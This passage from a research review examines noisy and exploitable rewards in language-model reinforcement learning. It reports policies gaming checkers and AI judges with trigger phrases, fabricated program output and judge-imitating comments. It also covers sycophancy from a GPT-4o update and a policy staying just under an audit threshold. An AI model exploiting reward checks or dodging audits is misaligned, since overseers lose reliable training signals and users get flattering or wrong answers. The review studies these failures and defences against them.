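J weights false negatives and false positives equally, but their effects differed in Rad and colleagues' experiments. Gupta and Joshi report that at a J of 0.3, accuracy reached 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% with correct rewards.

The gap formula suggests a reason. If a policy is right 15% of the time, a checker with an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.6 gives a gap of 0.85, while one with the rates swapped gives 0.63. If the policy is right 85% of the time, the two gaps are swapped. False positives may do more harm mainly while the policy is usually wrong, as it was in this experiment. The theory also predicts that false negatives do more harm late in training. Without them, the remaining share of wrong answers falls with the inverse square of training time, so doubling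 the training time cuts it to a quarter, whereas with them it only halves.

Plesner and colleagues also tried unequal error rates, but their design can't show which kind of error is worse. For each group of answers, a program made one decision about whether to flip the rewards of all the right answers and another about whether to flip those of all the wrong ones. If it flipped only one kind, every answer got the same reward and the model learned nothing from that group. If it flipped both, the advantages reversed. Swapping the two error rates doesn't change how often either outcome occurs.

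### When slower learning becomes a lasting loss

"Rate, not fate" assumes unlimited training and no KL penalty. With a fixed budget, a policy that learns more slowly may finish training at a lower accuracy. A KL penalty can make this loss of accuracy permanent, because noise weakens the reward signal but not the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

The size of this effect follows from the objective given earlier, average reward − β × KL. The policy that maximises it multiplies the reference model's odds of a right answer by e^(J/β). Suppose the reference model is right 20% of the time and β is 0.25. With a perfect checker (J = 1), the best policy is right 93% of the time. With a J of 0.4, it is right only 55% of the time, and more training won't help. Reducing β to 0.1 would restore the 93%, but it would also weaken the penalty that limits how far the policy can exploit any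 errors in the checker.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) also concludes that noisy rewards lead to a worse end point under fixed regularisation. According to Gupta and Joshi, random flips lowered scores in that study's experiments by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending heavily on the model. The runs had a fixed budget and a KL penalty but no clipping, a standard safeguard that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. In a short test, restoring clipping raised the noisy result by about six points.

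Noise can also damage abilities outside the training task. Gupta and Joshi report that in experiments by Cai and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, fell from 73.9% to 43.9% when its mathematics training contained uncorrected noise.

### The backward correction

If developers know both error rates, they can solve the formula for the true reward:

corrected reward = (observed reward − FPR) / J

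With an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.2, an accepted answer gets (1 − 0.1) / 0.7 ≈ 1.29 and a rejected one gets (0 − 0.1) / 0.7 ≈ −0.14. The averages come out right for both kinds of answer:

right answers: 0.8 × 1.29 + 0.2 × (−0.14) ≈ 1

wrong answers: 0.1 × 1.29 + 0.9 × (−0.14) ≈ 0

Cai and colleagues trace such corrections to earlier work on classifiers. In 2013, Natarajan and colleagues showed how to make an unbiased estimate of a classifier's true loss from randomly mislabelled data. Patrini and colleagues published loss corrections for neural networks in 2017 that became standard.

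The correction is right only on average, and individual rewards vary more as J shrinks. If both error rates are 0.4, J is 0.2 and the two rewards become 3 and −2. The variance of a right answer's reward is then 6, compared with 0.33 in the first example, so developers would need about 18 times as many samples to estimate its average equally well. When Cai and colleagues deliberately gave the method wrong error rates, it performed well with underestimates but did worse as the overestimates grew.

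### The forward correction

Cai and colleagues' other method needs only the false negative rate. It multiplies each answer's update by FNR if the checker accepts the answer and by FNR − 1 if the checker rejects it. With the same error rates, those weights are 0.2 and −0.8:

right answers: 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−0.8) = 0

wrong answers: 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × (−0.8) = −0.7

On average, training doesn't directly push right answers up or down, but it pushes wrong ones down with strength J. Since the probabilities of all answers add up to 1, right answers gain what wrong ones lose. The weights never exceed 1 in size, even when J is small. The method was also much less sensitive to a wrong estimate of the error rate.

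Neither correction identifies which verdicts were mistaken. Each assigns one value to every accepted answer and another to every rejected one, so it can change only the size of the updates and the threshold between reward and punishment. Ordinary GRPO would cancel both corrections, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives rewards of 1.29 and −0.14 the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0. Cai and colleagues therefore skip that normalisation in their corrected runs, so some of the improvement they measured may come from skipping it rather than from the correction.

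### Estimating the error rate during training

The false negative rate can drift as the policy changes, so Cai and colleagues track it by having a small language model, TinyV, recheck a random sample of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected.

Suppose the rule-based checker accepts 400 of 1,000 answers and rejects 600. TinyV reviews 60 of the rejected answers and overturns 10. That implies about 100 false negatives among the 600 rejected answers, and so about 500 right answers overall. The false negative rate is therefore about 100 / 500, or 20%. A moving average smooths the estimate from one step to the next. The method assumes that the rule-based checker accepts no wrong answers, which is roughly true in mathematics, and that TinyV's decisions are correct. If TinyV wrongly overturns rejections, the estimate will be too high.

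The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. "Appeals" means that training used TinyV's decision wherever it overturned a rejection, but did not correct the update.

| Source of reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.3% | 45.2% | 12.6% | 25.2% |
| Rule-based checker | 31.6% | 50.8% | 15.9% | 41.1% |
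| AI judge | 27.0% | 49.6% | 8.7% | 29.6% |
| Rule-based checker with appeals | 30.1% | 51.2% | 14.1% | 39.3% |
| Appeals and forward correction | 33.7% | 53.2% | 17.3% | 43.1% |

The forward correction gained 1.4 to 2.4 points over the rule-based checker. Appeals alone lowered accuracy for three of the four models, perhaps because TinyV accepted some wrong answers. *Noise-corrected GRPO*, which estimates both error rates and also adjusts for noise's effect on the standard deviation, reports gains of up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in code.

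Gains were much larger with artificial noise. In one test, Cai and colleagues set the FPR at 0.2 and the FNR at either 0.05 or 0.45, depending on the answer's format. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B fell from 20.3% to 17.6% without a correction, but rose to 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one. The corrections therefore tolerate some violation of their assumptions. The fall without a correction is surprising because J was at least 0.35 for every format, so the simple theory predicts improvement. Rejecting some formats far more often may have pushed the policy towards particular formats, or the training set-up may have amplified the noise.

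### Wrong labels that follow the model's own errors

Unlike random error, a wrong answer key repeats the same mistake every time the question comes up. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, built the most harmful version by using Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own wrong answers as the key. They first removed answers that were actually right. Such answers had made mislabelling look less damaging in an earlier study, whose data was supposedly all mislabelled.

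Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong labels grew, by 1.5 points at 10% and 9.8 points at 100%. With every label wrong, the model did no better than one rewarded just for putting an answer in a box. When it had several attempts at each problem, it also solved fewer problems than before training.

Zhu and Kang then tried five modified training algorithms on data with half of the labels wrong, including the forward correction, which they supplied with the true error rates. None consistently beat ordinary GRPO, and all finished between 3.1 and 7.3 points below training on correct labels.

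J helps explain why. Suppose the answer key is wrong on half the questions, and 40% of the policy's wrong attempts on those questions match the key. If the policy is right equally often on both halves, the overall FNR is 0.5 and the overall FPR is 0.2, so J is 0.3. But J is 1 on the correctly labelled questions and −0.4 on the mislabelled ones, where the checker rejects every right answer and rewards a common mistake. A correction based on the overall rates scales the rewards on both halves in the same way, so training still reinforces that mistake.

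The model's behaviour in training fits this account. It earned 149% more reward on the wrong labels than on correct ones, because the wrong labels matched answers it already tended to give. Its answers also became less varied. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop".

*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) calls a wrong label active if the policy sometimes produces that answer, in which case training reinforces it. If the policy never produces it, the label is inactive and only wastes the question. Zhu and Kang's results suggest that inactive labels can also do harm. When they used random numbers from 1 to 1,000 as the answer key, accuracy ended up 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. The policy may have learned from the rare guesses that happened to match, because a single accepted answer in a group of 16 has a large advantage, about 3.9.

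Repairing the labels works better than correcting the update. Zhu and Kang also repaired the labels in the sample of database-query tasks mentioned earlier. Five models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher when trained on the repaired set than on the original. When trained on the original set with the forward correction, they still scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than when trained on the repaired set.

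Correcting labels by hand is slow, and *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* proposes an automatic method. During training, it replaces a label with the model's most common answer if that answer is becoming more frequent and has stayed the most common across updates. This raised accuracy by an average of 3.6 to 3.9 points on benchmarks similar to the training data when 10% to 90% of labels were wrong. The method can introduce errors if the model keeps giving the same wrong answer.

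### Why did random rewards improve some Qwen models?

If J is zero, the policy should learn nothing. Yet Gupta and Joshi describe a 2025 study in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer mathematics competition. Researchers have offered three explanations.

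The original study attributes the gains to clipping, which limits how much one update can raise a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a probability of 50% can rise to 60%, but a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Random updates could therefore favour what the model already does often. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in a style resembling computer code, and the study links this style to better answers.

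*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word or nearly so, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, according to Gupta and Joshi. On the study's new calculation problems, which no model could have memorised, Qwen improved steadily with correct rewards, but random rewards produced at most small, unstable gains, and inverted rewards quickly ruined its performance.

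A third group of researchers attributes the gains from random rewards to the strength of the model. They calculate that the bias from clipping is too small for the model to learn from, and they report gains in models outside the Qwen family too, which memorisation by Qwen can't explain.

Memorisation could explain why a small change in behaviour raises the score on an old benchmark so much, but not what causes the change. Learning to present answers in the expected format may also contribute. The set-up clearly matters, because Lv and colleagues also used a Qwen model and the same benchmark, yet their training collapsed when they flipped half of the rewards.

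The dispute also weakens the evidence for noise tolerance, because much of that evidence comes from Qwen models and older mathematics tests. Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers train with random and format-only rewards for comparison, use more than one family of models, and test on problems published after the models were trained.

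## What happens when the learner can find and exploit the errors?

The theory of random noise assumes that a checker's error rates, and therefore J, stay fixed while the policy changes. They change if the policy can affect when an error occurs. Suppose a checker accepts any answer containing a certain phrase, and consider a problem that the policy can't yet solve. If the policy writes the phrase in 2% of its attempts, about 15% of groups of eight will contain it. Usually only one attempt in such a group has the phrase, and it gets an advantage of +2.65, so the policy becomes more likely to write the phrase again. Once 10% of attempts contain the phrase, it appears in 57% of groups, and at 30% it appears in 94%. This continues until nearly every attempt contains the phrase. All the rewards in a group are then equal, so the policy stops learning.

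The phrase also works on every problem, while learning to solve one problem helps only partly with the next. Learning to exploit a checker can therefore be easier than learning the task.

### Which triggers do damage?

Egashira and colleagues planted triggers of this kind in a checker for sums of decimal numbers, where a program can compute every true answer. With an error-free checker, Qwen3-1.7B-Base improved from 20.6% to 85.6% accuracy. When the checker also accepted any answer containing "Certainly", accuracy reached only 64.3%. When the trigger was "python", as in the earlier example, accuracy fell to 0.6%.

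The policies didn't just insert the word into their usual answers. With "Certainly", they opened with the word and then mostly solved the problem correctly. With "python", they wrote a program and made up its output. The damage therefore depends on the behaviour that comes with the trigger, which Egashira and colleagues measure as

conditional advantage = average true advantage of the answers that contain the trigger

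where an error-free checker supplies the rewards. The value is positive if answers with the trigger tend to be better than the policy's other answers. They then trained about 60 policies, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of them show the pattern.

| Phrase the checker accepts | Answers containing it at the start | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
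| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

A phrase that accompanies good work spreads with it, even if the phrase starts out rare. Training then levels off because the checker accepts everything. A phrase that accompanies bad work can take over if it is common at the start, but if it is rare, the policy learns to solve the problems first and the phrase fades. Gupta and Joshi say the damage follows the product of starting frequency and conditional advantage. Both factors matter, but the product doesn't correctly rank these four results by damage, and its magnitude is only twice as large for the ruinous "reason step by" as for the harmless "let me verify".

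The learner can still exploit a checker that makes few errors at the start. When the checker accepted answers within a certain distance of the true sum, training levelled off. When it accepted them on only one side of the true sum, it wrongly accepted fewer answers at first, but the policy ended up worse, probably because it learned to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

A trigger is much less dangerous when it works only some of the time. When the checker accepted "python" answers only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it. This may be because such answers get an average reward of 0.5, and the policy gets more than that by trying to solve the problems once it can solve more than half of them.

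Policies also adapt to false negatives, but with the opposite effect. In one run, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, which lowered the false negative rate, and accuracy recovered after a delay.

### Small policies against frozen judges

Those errors were artificial. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) studied the errors that AI judges already make. Wang trained Qwen2.5 policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. A fixed judge, which saw no reference answers, supplied the reward. Wang tried 12 combinations of policy and judge, without a KL penalty.

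The table shows results for the smaller policy, which answered 33% of held-out problems correctly before this training. AUC, measured at the start, is the chance that a judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. For the two columns on wrong answers, each judge's threshold is set to accept 80% of right answers at the start.

| Judge | AUC | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted, steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
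|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.759 | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 9% |

The share of held-out answers that the Qwen2.5 3B judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while accuracy fell. Average accuracy did not rise by more than four points at any evaluation in any of the 12 combinations.

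Wang also trained both policies on the true reward. The larger policy gained 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges' rewards were responsible for its earlier lack of progress. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, with an interval that includes zero, so it might not have improved in 150 steps under any reward. The weak judges' rewards still caused its accuracy to collapse, which didn't happen with the true reward.

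A developer watching the training answers could have missed all this, because the accuracy of those answers rose in 11 of the 12 combinations. The policies sampled their answers at random during training, but always chose the most probable next token in the held-out test. In the four combinations Wang checked, the training answers had mostly become more like the ones the policy would already have given in the test. The wrong answers that the judges accepted were also hard to spot. One solution was correct until its last line, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

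### Does the judge or the capability gap set the pace?

A policy might exploit a judge quickly because the judge is poor, or because the policy is strong compared with the judge. Weakening the judge doesn't separate the two explanations, because it also changes the gap between judge and policy. Wang therefore compared policy-judge pairs for which the two explanations imply different results. The 3B judge had a bigger lead over the 0.5B policy than the 7B judge had over the 1.5B policy. If the gap sets the pace, the 0.5B policy should have taken at least as long as the 1.5B policy to exploit its judge. But after about 26 steps, the 0.5B policy's judge accepted half of the wrong answers that it would originally have rejected, while the 1.5B policy took about 90 steps to reach that point. A second comparison gave the same result.

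The final extent of the exploitation also tended to be greater with lower-quality judges. Its correlation with the judge's AUC was −0.69, compared with −0.30 for the capability gap, but 12 combinations are too few to show that these correlations differ. A judge's size is also a poor guide across model families, since the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended up with false positive rates from 47% to 89%. Only one of Wang's judges was smaller than its policy, and it could solve about as many problems as the policy could, so the study provides little evidence about judges that are clearly weaker than the policy.

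In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied a model that learned to exploit its judge's errors. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The model started out slightly less accurate than the judge on the problems but soon passed it. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained comments that imitated the judge or another participant. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Weakening the judge further made the exploitation faster.

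### Overoptimisation of reward models

Researchers call this rise and fall overoptimisation. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits Gao, Schulman and Hilton with showing that optimising against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower the score from a better one. According to Wang, the curves in their 2022 scaling laws changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, and larger reward models led to less overoptimisation. A policy with 6 billion parameters overoptimised about as much as one with 1.2 billion.

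Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured how much of a policy's gain in reward is real. They put the proxy and quality scores on a common scale, in standard deviations, and calculated

unbacked share = 1 − (gain in quality ÷ gain in proxy reward)

The unbacked share is the part of the rise in proxy reward that isn't matched by a rise in quality. If the proxy reward rises by 2 and quality by 1.2, the unbacked share is 40%. The policies had 1 to 2 billion parameters and were trained with two reward models, both 79.8% accurate on held-out comparisons. The table also shows how the policies answered ordinary factual questions and questions about invented things, such as studies and towns.

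| Policy | Reward model | Unbacked share | Factual questions left unanswered | Details made up about invented things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (before training) | – | 10% | 83% |
| Llama | None (before training) | – | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 41% | 10% | 97% |
| Llama | Qwen | 61% | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen | Llama | 43% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Llama | 66% | 98% | 30% |

Two equally accurate reward models thus taught policies opposite faults. The Qwen reward model rewarded confident detail, while the Llama reward model rewarded signs of diligence, so policies trained with the Llama model explained how to look up an answer instead of giving it. Training with the Llama reward model changed the policies much more, because both policies already made up details in most cases before training.

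Quality levelled off in these runs instead of falling. The quality score was the average of two larger reward models, so the unbacked shares depend on how good those models are. AI judges from another family agreed with the score on about 86% of comparisons.

Wang, Du and colleagues also tested whether a policy can more easily exploit a reward model built from the same base model. Reward models overrated answers from their own family by 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations more than unrelated reward models did. This bias was present before any optimisation, and training against a related reward model didn't lead to detectably more exploitation. At an equal distance from the starting policy, the unbacked share differed by 0.2 percentage points between related and unrelated pairs, with an interval of about 10 points either way. All the reward models learned from the same preference data, so this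 result applies only to what models share from pretraining.

The amount of training data mattered more than how closely the models were related. When a reward model chose the best of 64 answers, the unbacked share fell from 42% with 5,000 training pairs to 17% with 80,000.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring an earlier version three days later.

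The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, said the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". This fits a conjecture by Wang, Du and colleagues, who found that sycophancy didn't grow in their experiments but suggest that it would if a reward model favoured agreement.

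*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI's offline evaluations missed the problem before release. Some testers found the model slightly off, but the company launched the update because it did well in A/B tests, which compare two versions on real users. The A/B tests and the new reward both measured users' approval, so the tests were unlikely to reveal that the model was winning approval in the wrong way.

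The ratings may not have been the only cause. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's early assessment that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may together have caused the problem.

### Why accuracy before training overstates reliability

The judges in the GSM8K experiments never changed, but their false positive rates rose steeply because the policies made different mistakes. Suppose 80 of a policy's 100 answers are wrong, and the judge rejects all of them except four that share a flaw, so its false positive rate is 5%. Training makes the flaw more common and the mistakes that the judge rejects rarer. If the policy later gives 40 wrong answers and 30 have the flaw, the judge's false positive rate is 75%. An audit before training can therefore underestimate the later rate, because it measures the judge on the starting policy's mix of mistakes and training shifts that mix towards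 the ones the judge misses.

A judge can therefore be more accurate than a rule-based checker on a fixed test set and still be worse to train with. Huang, Zeng and colleagues found this for mathematics, as Egashira and colleagues point out. In another study, cited by Gupta and Joshi, judges checked medical answers against lists of criteria. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet grew from 39% to 65% during training, but there was no such trend with a strong judge. Most of this evidence comes from judges without reference answers, and Gupta and Joshi treat drift in checkers that have reference answers as a hypothesis.

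Repeating the audit on the policy's current answers can also mislead, as Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) show in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*. Suppose an answer must be correct and in a box, and one checker looks only for the box. If developers test that checker against overall success, its score is

AUC = (1 − q) × AUC on failures without a box + q × AUC on failures with a box

where q is the share of failed answers that do have a box. A perfect box checker gets 1 on the first kind of failure. It gets 0.5 on the second, because it gives successes and boxed failures the same score. Its overall AUC is therefore 1 − q/2. As a policy trained on GSM8K learned to use boxes, q rose from 0.16 to 0.96, which lowers a perfect checker's AUC from 0.92 to 0.52. Developers could conclude that the checker had failed when the policy had simply mastered the format. They can avoid this by testing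 the checker on answers with and without boxes.

### Repairing tests and retraining judges

According to Gupta and Joshi, only seven studies have tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. None of these studies tested the methods for correcting random noise as a defence.

The best-controlled experiment on repairing tests involved errors that the policy wasn't exploiting. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on 250 programming tasks, using either the original tests, about three per task, or about 105 stricter ones. As mentioned earlier, wrongly accepted programs inflated the reward without hurting held-out accuracy. With Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, the original tests gave 8.4 points more reward during training, but held-out accuracy differed by only 0.2 points.

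The wrong programs don't seem to have shared a trick. On the task that produced the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, and untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake. Better tests therefore made the reported reward more accurate but did little to improve the models' ability. Zhang could also predict which tasks would reward wrong programs by checking 16 answers per task before training.

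Retraining a judge has reduced errors that policies exploit. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly by producing empty answers that the judge accepted. Fine-tuning the judge on examples it had wrongly accepted cut the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42. It also prevented all eight collapses across two datasets. But a new search still found inputs that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time, and the experiment used only one pairing of policy and judge.

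Developers can also keep updating the source of reward during training. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) trained a reward to distinguish a policy's answers from human demonstrations. When the reward was frozen, the policy exploited it by changing the length of its answers. Refitting the reward to recent answers let the reward adapt.

Retraining a checker only on a policy's recent answers is risky, because a policy that has mastered a requirement no longer produces examples of breaking it. In an experiment with ECG data, Cieślak and Łubiński found that such retraining made a checker worse at catching violations, including those by a model it hadn't seen before. Keeping old failures in the training data prevented this decline.

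### Trusted checks, KL penalties and debate

Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty checker with an error-free one at regular intervals. When they did this at one step in ten, most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. To prevent the "python" collapse, they had to do it at every second step. Even then, the policies usually kept writing the trigger, but they learned to combine it with correct work. Once every answer contained the trigger, the faulty checker gave all answers the same reward, so only the error-free checker affected what the policies learned.

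Wang, Du and colleagues audited individual answers instead. They replaced an audited answer's proxy reward with its quality score and subtracted a penalty if the proxy had overrated the answer by too much. They set the penalty so that its size times the probability of an audit stayed constant. AI judges then compared each trained policy's answers with the starting model's.

| Method | Win rate against the starting model |
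|---|---|
| No audits | 66.6% |
| Random audits of 2% of answers, large fines | 67.2% |
| Random audits of 20%, small fines | 71.4% |
| Audits where two reward models disagree | 73.1% |
| Length penalty | 60.4% |
| Lower of two reward models' scores | 61.4% |

Frequent audits with small penalties worked better than rare audits with large ones, probably in part because a few huge penalties dominated the updates. Targeted audits did best and checked only about 8% of answers. The policy also showed faint signs of learning to stay just below the level of disagreement that triggered an audit. All these runs used one Qwen policy and one Qwen reward model.

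A KL penalty limits how far a policy can drift from its starting point, but exploiting a common trigger requires little drift. If the starting policy writes a trigger in a share f of its answers, the trained policy can write that trigger every time with a KL divergence of ln(1/f). For a trigger found in 1% of answers, the divergence is 4.6 nats. With a penalty coefficient β of 0.005, the penalty would be only 0.023. If the trigger raised the average reward from 0.2 to 1, β would have to be about 0.17 to cancel the gain, and a β that large would also hold back real improvement.

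Wang, Du and colleagues' results are consistent with this. In single runs, quality fell by 0.067 standard deviations from its peak when β was 0.001, but by at most 0.007 when β was 0.01 or 0.05. At the standard setting of 0.005, the penalty may have prevented a decline in quality, but 41% to 66% of the gain in reward was still unbacked.

Kenton and colleagues tried to help the judge by training the policy to play a second role as a critic, which earned more reward the less often the judge accepted the solution. The judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the policy's accuracy reached 74.7% and held. Training with the judge alone had peaked at 72.6%, and training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed 45% of the gap. But the critic could exploit the judge too. In early experiments it won almost every time by writing at great length. The researchers had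 to limit it to 150 words or fewer, which also left it less room to explain subtle errors.

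## When should a student trust its teacher?

A teacher model's outputs are usually less noisy than real outcomes, which depend partly on chance. But teachers also make systematic mistakes, and a student trained to match a teacher learns those too. Real outcomes are right on average, so developers who have both sources can choose between the teacher's slight bias and the noise in the outcomes.

### Biased teacher or noisy outcomes?

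Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration*, work out this choice exactly for linear regression. The student predicts a number as a weighted sum of d features and learns the weights from n examples. If it learns from outcomes, its expected error is

σ²d / (n − d − 1)

If it learns from the teacher's predictions, its expected error is

B + τ²d / (n − d − 1)

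Error here means the average squared gap between the student's prediction and the best possible one. σ² and τ² are the variances of the random noise in the outcomes and in the teacher's predictions, and B is the average squared size of the teacher's systematic error. With more examples, the noise terms shrink towards zero, but B stays the same. A teacher that is less noisy than the outcomes is therefore the better source only when n is below

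d + 1 + d(σ² − τ²) / B

Suppose there are 100 features, the outcome noise is 1, the teacher noise is 0.1 and the bias floor B is 0.05. The crossover is then 101 + 100 × 0.9 / 0.05 = 1,901 examples.

| Examples | Error, outcomes only | Error, teacher only | Error, best mix | Teacher's share of the mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.251 | 0.075 | 0.058 | 77% |
| 1,901 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.028 | 50% |
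| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.051 | 0.008 | 17% |

The last two columns use Sudjianto and Burakov's formula for training on a weighted average of the outcome and the teacher's prediction. If the two sources' random errors are independent, training on the average works better than training on either source alone, so a developer past the crossover still gains a little from keeping the teacher.

Teacher labels are often cheaper to collect than outcomes, which a comparison of equal numbers ignores. The difference hardly matters in this example, because even unlimited teacher labels can't bring the error below 0.05, and 2,101 outcomes are enough to match that.

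The result assumes that the true relationship is linear, that the features follow a normal distribution, and that the student fits the weights by least squares to more than d + 1 examples. It also assumes that the teacher's systematic error is linear and that the teacher did not learn from the student's examples. In simulations with five features and feature distributions with heavier tails than the normal, the error of the student trained on outcomes was 35% above the formula's value with 12 examples and 7% above it with 95.

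Language models break most of these assumptions, so Sudjianto and Burakov tested only the direction of the result. Their models predicted whether a company would pay a customer who had complained about a credit card. The teacher was a simple statistical model fitted to complaints from 2015 to 2018, and the students were small language models trained on 64,000 later complaints. When missing a payout cost four times as much as an unnecessary review, the teacher's decisions cost 90.0 per 1,000 complaints. The student trained on the teacher's predictions cost 89.6, and the one trained on outcomes cost 82.7. Each student was trained only once, and a second measure of accuracy didn't show a clear difference between them.

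A developer who scored the first student against its teacher would have found nothing wrong, because agreement with a teacher doesn't reveal the teacher's bias.

### A teacher's signal on every token

In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer, and the teacher then calculates how probable each token was, given everything the student had written up to that point. Each token's advantage is

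advantage = log(teacher's probability ÷ student's probability)

If the student gives a token a probability of 40% and the teacher gives it 80%, the advantage is +0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 10% instead, the advantage is −1.39. Averaged over the student's own tokens, the advantage is minus the KL divergence between student and teacher, so training amounts to reducing a KL penalty with the teacher as the reference model.

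Getting a signal from the teacher on every token makes training efficient. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* reports that distillation reproduced Qwen3's results on reasoning benchmarks with a fraction of the compute used by reinforcement learning.

The formula does not depend on whether the answer is right, and the teacher has to score text it would not have written. Suppose the student writes that 4 × 7 = 26 and then adds 5. The teacher will probably give 31 a high probability because it follows from the line before, so the wrong answer may get a positive advantage. A correct solution in an unusual style can get negative advantages because the teacher gives its wording a low probability.

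A teacher's preferred step can also be right but unsuitable for the student. Suppose that step leads to the correct answer 90% of the time when the teacher finishes the solution, but only 20% of the time when the student does. If the student's own approach works 50% of the time, copying the teacher's step lowers the student's success rate. *When to Follow the Teacher* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) shows that distillation can lower a student's reward even when the teacher is stronger.

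### How often does the signal point the wrong way?

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, measured how noisy a teacher's signal is, using Qwen3-1.7B as the student and three larger Qwen3 models as teachers. For each of 500 mathematics questions, they took one right and one wrong response from the student and looked at the tokens of the final answer, which a checker can verify. They counted the teacher's signal as noisy if it gave a right answer a negative advantage or a wrong answer a positive one.

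The 4-billion-parameter teacher gave negative advantages to 20.4% of right answers and positive ones to 40.8% of wrong answers, for a noise rate of 30.6%. The rate was 34.7% with the 30-billion-parameter teacher and 50.6% with the 235-billion-parameter one. The largest teacher's rate came from giving negative advantages to nearly all answers (97.8% of right ones and 96.6% of wrong ones), not from guessing at random. If a positive advantage counts as acceptance, J is about 0.39 for the smallest teacher and about −0.01 for the largest.

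Ding and Zhang attribute the pattern to the growing difference between student and teacher. The formula supports this explanation. Because a KL divergence is never negative, the average advantage can never be positive, however good the student's text is, and it becomes more negative as the teacher's probabilities differ more from the student's.

They then trained one student on all the answers, one on only those with noisy signals, and one on only those without. All three reached similar accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition after a similar number of steps.

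### What does the student learn, if not the right answers?

Ding and Zhang argue that distillation works mostly by suppressing tokens to which the student itself assigns low probability, which doesn't require a teacher. Just over half of all tokens had an advantage within 0.0001 of zero, mostly because both models gave them a probability close to 1. Training only on the student's most probable tokens achieved nothing, even with random advantages. Training only on its least probable 20% worked about as well as using every token. When the researchers replaced the teacher's advantages on those tokens with a fixed −0.5, the student still improved about as much. A fixed +0.2 made it produce gibberish.

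The filtering experiment is weaker evidence than it first appears, because it sorted whole answers by only the few tokens that state the result. The thousands of reasoning tokens before them kept the teacher's signal in every run, and that signal may have been useful even in the "noisy" answers. The noise rate also doesn't account for the size of an advantage. A teacher that gave right answers an advantage of −0.01 and wrong answers −3 would have a noise rate of 50% but would still push the student mainly away from wrong answers.

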